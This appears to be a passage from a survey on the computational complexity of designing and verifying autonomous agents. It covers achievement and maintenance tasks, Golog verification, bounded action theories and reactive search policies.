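Wooldridge (2000), in *The computational complexity of agent design problems*, studied the related agent design problem, which is to decide whether we can construct an agent that always succeeds at a given task in a given environment. In the verification problem, the agent is also given, and we only check whether it succeeds.

Stewart (2003), in *The complexity of achievement and maintenance problems in agent-based systems*, defines an environment by

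- a finite set of states, one of which is the initial state;
- a finite set of actions;
- a function τ that takes the whole history so far and the agent's next action, and returns the set of states that may come next;
- a bound b on the number of actions in a run.

An agent is a function that picks an action for each history. In an achievement task, every run must contain a goal state. For example, a delivery robot must deliver a parcel within b actions. In a maintenance task, no run may contain a bad state, such as one where the robot has dropped the parcel.

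The results depend on how the input describes the environment. τ is a program that runs in polynomial time, not a table, so a short input can describe an environment with an enormous number of histories. The input's size includes the value of b, so no run has more actions than the input's size. Wooldridge's original definition had no b and instead required run lengths to be "polynomial" in the numbers of states and actions, which, as Stewart points out, makes no sense for a single environment. Wooldridge's proofs essentially still work with the corrected definition.

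These are the main complexity classes:

- P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size.
- NP contains the problems for which every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.
- co-NP contains the problems for which every "no" has such a proof.
- PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
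- EXPTIME and 2EXPTIME allow exponential and doubly exponential time.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it.

Verification is in co-NP if the agent picks its actions in polynomial time, because a single failing run proves that the agent fails. Design is harder because an agent may need a different action for each of exponentially many histories, so even writing the agent down can take too long. Wooldridge proved that the design problem is PSPACE-complete for both achievement and maintenance tasks.

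### Agent design as a game

To see why design is this hard, we can turn another PSPACE-complete problem into it. The other problem is to decide whether a formula such as

∃x₁ ∀y₁ ∃x₂ ∀y₂ φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂)

is true, where each variable is 0 or 1. The formula is true if we can choose x₁ so that, whatever y₁ is, we can choose x₂ so that φ holds whatever y₂ is. We build an environment with the states 0, 1 and "goal" and the actions 0 and 1:

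1. In round i, the agent's action sets xᵢ.
2. The environment then moves to state 0 or 1, which sets yᵢ. The function τ allows both.
3. After the last round, the agent acts once more. From the history, τ works out whether φ is true. If it is, the next state is "goal", and otherwise it is 0.

An agent succeeds in every run exactly when its choices of the x values make φ true whatever the environment does, so such an agent exists exactly when the formula is true. For example, if φ is "x₂ = y₁", the agent can copy the environment's first move. If φ is "x₁ = y₁", no agent can guarantee success, because it has to set x₁ before it sees y₁.

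This environment has only three states and two actions. Stewart proved that design is PSPACE-complete even at this size, using a similar reduction from a kind of Turing machine, and classified the smaller cases too:

| States | Actions | Design problem | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 2 or more | PSPACE-complete | The agent may have to adapt to what the environment does |
| 2 | 2 or more | NP-complete | The agent learns nothing until it has succeeded or failed, so a fixed list of actions is enough |
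| 3 or more | 1 | co-NP-complete | There is in effect only one agent to check |
| 2 | 1 | P-complete | There is in effect only one run to check |

Achievement and maintenance fall into the same complexity classes. Stewart considers runs of up to 2ᵇ actions more realistic for maintenance, and if runs can be that long, the hardest case needs exponential memory.

Without a bound, both problems are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every input. Suppose the environment simulates one step of a Turing machine each time the agent acts, and moves to the goal state if the machine halts. The agent then succeeds exactly when the machine halts, which no algorithm can decide for all machines. When a successful agent exists for an achievement task, an algorithm can confirm this by trying b = 1, 2, 3 and so on until it finds one. No algorithm can always do this for maintenance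 tasks.

### When only the current state matters

Design becomes much easier if τ depends only on the current state and the agent's action. The following algorithm then solves achievement tasks in polynomial time:

1. Mark every goal state.
2. Mark every state in which some action can lead only to marked states.
3. Repeat step 2 up to b times, or until it marks nothing new.

A successful agent exists exactly when the algorithm marks the initial state. In each marked state, the agent takes the action that led the algorithm to mark it. The problem is P-complete. If every action has only one possible result, it reduces to finding a path in a graph.

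However, "polynomial" here refers to the number of states. If the input describes a state by n facts that can each be true or false, there are 2ⁿ states to mark. Planning with facts of this kind is PSPACE-complete even when every action has a single, predictable result. Jamroga warns in *Easy Yet Hard* that changing the context of a model checking problem can change its complexity results. We therefore need to know what the input lists before we can interpret a low complexity class. For example, *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012) shows that model checking stays polynomial in the size of the model for belief-desire-intention agents that must restore a condition whenever it fails, such as refuelling when the tank is low. But the model may be exponentially larger than the agent program.

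One can also restrict the agent to be reactive, so that it chooses each action from the current state alone. Such an agent is a short table, so an algorithm can guess the table and then check that no run fails. This puts the problem of deciding whether a successful agent exists in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes between NP and PSPACE. *On the Computational Complexity of Designing Bounded Agents* (Laurence, Dunne and Wooldridge, 2003) proves that the problem is complete for that level. *Creating Teams of Simple Agents for Specified Tasks* (2022) shows that verifying and designing teams of simple reflex agents is also intractable in general, even if the agents move and sense without error.

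### Why verifying Golog programs is undecidable

The environments so far had finitely many states. Golog, an agent language, allows infinitely many, because its programs can refer to an unlimited number of objects. It is based on the situation calculus, a logic in which do(a, s) stands for the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. A program combines actions with tests, choices and repetition. For example,

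(answer | drive)*; release

means that the robot answers calls or drives, any number of times and in any order, and then releases the parcel. The designer also writes axioms for when each action is possible and how it changes each fluent.

These axioms can describe a Turing machine. One fluent gives the symbol in each cell of the tape, another the position of the head, and a third the machine's internal state. An algorithm that could decide whether any given Golog program eventually reaches its goal could therefore decide whether any given Turing machine halts.

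Researchers first verified Golog programs by hand, according to *LTLf Synthesis on First-Order Agent Programs in Nondeterministic Environments* (Hofmann and Claßen, 2024). A later system verified them automatically but might never finish. Others then looked for restrictions under which a verification algorithm always finishes.

### Bounding the number of facts

*Bounded Situation Calculus Action Theories* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and Patrizi, 2015) restricts how many facts can be true at once. A set of axioms is bounded by b if, in every situation the agent can reach, each fluent holds for fewer than b objects or combinations of objects. Infinitely many objects can still appear over a whole run.

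In their example, a robot moves items around a warehouse with a shipping dock and k storage locations. New items arrive at the dock, and the robot can move an item to any free location or ship it from the dock. Each location holds at most one item, so at most k + 1 facts of the form "item x is at location l" are true at once, even if new items keep arriving forever.

Their proof treats two situations as the same if they differ only in the names of the objects involved. With one storage shelf and a dock, this leaves four abstract states:

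| Contents of the warehouse | What can happen next |
|---|---|
| Nothing | An item arrives at the dock |
| An item at the dock | The robot ships it or moves it to the shelf |
| An item on the shelf | The robot moves it to the dock, or another item arrives |
| An item in each place | The robot ships the one at the dock |

We can now check properties by searching this graph. From every state, it is possible to empty the warehouse. But a run that starts with an item in the warehouse may never empty it, because a new item may arrive each time the robot ships one.

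For properties about a particular item, the abstraction must also track each item's identity. It can do this only while the item is in the warehouse, so the logic that De Giacomo and colleagues use cannot express that an item leaves and later returns.

They prove that verification is decidable for all bounded theories and that it is EXPTIME-complete. Their method can also check whether a theory stays within a given bound, provided its initial situation does. If a theory is not bounded, the designer can block any action that would exceed the bound, as a phone does when its photo storage is full. Alternatively, the designer can make facts expire after a fixed number of actions unless the agent confirms them. A robot would then forget where it last saw an object, which is often sensible in a busy building.

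A KGP agent is not bounded, because KB₀ keeps every record. Even if old records expired, the theorem would not apply directly, because KGP's rules compare times and the abstraction represents only whether two objects are the same or different.

### From checking Golog programs to finding policies

Other restrictions limit the form of the axioms instead of the number of facts. Hofmann and Claßen limit formulas to two variables, with some exceptions for the arguments of actions, and require the rules for which objects an action affects to be acyclic. For example, driving a truck may change the location of everything inside it, however many parcels there are, so the fluent "location" depends on the fluent "inside". "Inside" then cannot depend on "location" in the same way.

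Earlier work had shown that verification is decidable under this restriction. Hofmann and Claßen's 2025 conference paper moves from verification to design. Their algorithm looks for a policy that completes the Golog program and satisfies a temporal formula whatever the environment does. In their motivating example, a robot serves coffee and may drop a cup, while customers can order at any time. The environment may act any number of times before the robot can respond. The algorithm builds a finite graph of the program's possible executions and solves a game on it. It worked in experiments with an unlimited number of objects.

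Often no strategy can guarantee success. The agent can then look for a best-effort strategy, one that no other strategy beats. One strategy beats another if it does at least as well against every behaviour of the environment and better against at least one (*LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains*, 2025). *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management* (2026) shows that finding a best-effort strategy is 2EXPTIME-complete when several agents each have a goal in temporal logic over finite runs.

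### Searching for a missing person

A designer often has a policy already and wants to know whether it works. Saribatur describes work with Thomas Eiter on this problem in *Reactive Policies in Dynamic Environments for Action Languages*. Their example is an agent that must find a missing person in an unknown environment. Planning the whole search in advance would mean considering every possible layout. Instead, the agent follows a policy such as "move to the farthest visible point" to choose a target. It plans a route there, looks around when it arrives, and chooses the next target.

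A policy works if every run contains a state in which the goal holds. The printed definition considers only infinite runs, so a policy that gets stuck would count as working. We must also require that the agent always has a next step.

Suppose the agent always moves to the farthest point it can see. It is searching a straight corridor with a side room halfway along, and it can see into the room only if it stops at the door. From each end of the corridor, the farthest visible point is the other end, so the agent walks back and forth forever and never finds a person in the side room. If it instead moves to the farthest visible point it has not yet visited, it eventually stops at the door.

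But the agent now has to remember where it has been. In a corridor with 10 stopping points, there are up to 10 × 2¹⁰ = 10,240 combinations of the agent's position and the points it has visited. Saribatur reduces the number of states by clustering those that differ only in information irrelevant to the policy. Under suitable conditions, every run of the clustered system corresponds to a real run, so a counterexample in the clustered system shows that the policy really fails.

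Deciding whether an agent achieves its goals is PSPACE-complete when the input describes states by facts and the agent can compute its next move with a polynomial amount of memory. The problem is in PSPACE because the policy fails if it can reach a loop that avoids the goal, and an algorithm can search for such a loop while storing only a few states at a time. It is PSPACE-hard because the facts can encode a Turing machine with a limited tape. *Reactive Maintenance Policies over Equalized States* notes that clustering can change the worst-case complexity under some conditions. For example, if only a polynomial number of clusters remains, an algorithm can visit them all in turn, although each step between clusters may still require solving a planning problem.

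If the person moves, even a sensible policy may fail. Suppose the person and the agent are in a ring-shaped corridor with 10 positions, and the agent always takes the shorter way round towards the person. The person can keep running away. Saribatur therefore uses a weaker property, k-maintainability, which is due to Chitta Baral and colleagues. A policy has this property if, from every state that can arise, the agent reaches its goal within k steps when the environment leaves it undisturbed for that long. In the ring, the agent is never more than 5 steps from the person, so the policy has the property for k = 5. An algorithm can check k-maintainability in time polynomial in the number of states, but the result does not show that the person will ever stand still for 5 steps.

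### What worst-case results mean for a particular agent

All these results are about algorithms that must handle every input of some kind, so they do not show that any particular agent is hard to verify. For example, verifying Golog programs is undecidable in general, but the warehouse has a proof with four abstract states.

Tools can be useful even for problems in a high complexity class. Model checking with linear temporal logic is PSPACE-complete, and tools such as SPIN do it routinely, although Stewart judged in 2003 that PSPACE-complete problems were out of reach of the heuristics that handle many NP-complete ones. *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management* gives a more extreme example: constructing a strategy from a temporal formula over finite runs is 2EXPTIME-complete, but existing tools scale well in practice.

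The results rule out a tool that is always correct, always finishes and is fast on every input. This is proven for EXPTIME-complete problems, such as verifying bounded theories, but for PSPACE-complete problems it depends on the standard assumption that PSPACE is larger than P. A designer can respond by keeping the agent small, or by supplying part of the proof, such as the decreasing quantity in a goal decomposition tree.

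With a theorem about all KGP agents, we don't have to search through each agent's runs, but we still have to check that the agent satisfies the theorem's premises. In the Denver trip example, one premise was that a plan exists and the planner finds it. Deciding whether a plan exists is a planning problem, so checking that premise can be as hard as the search the theorem was meant to avoid.
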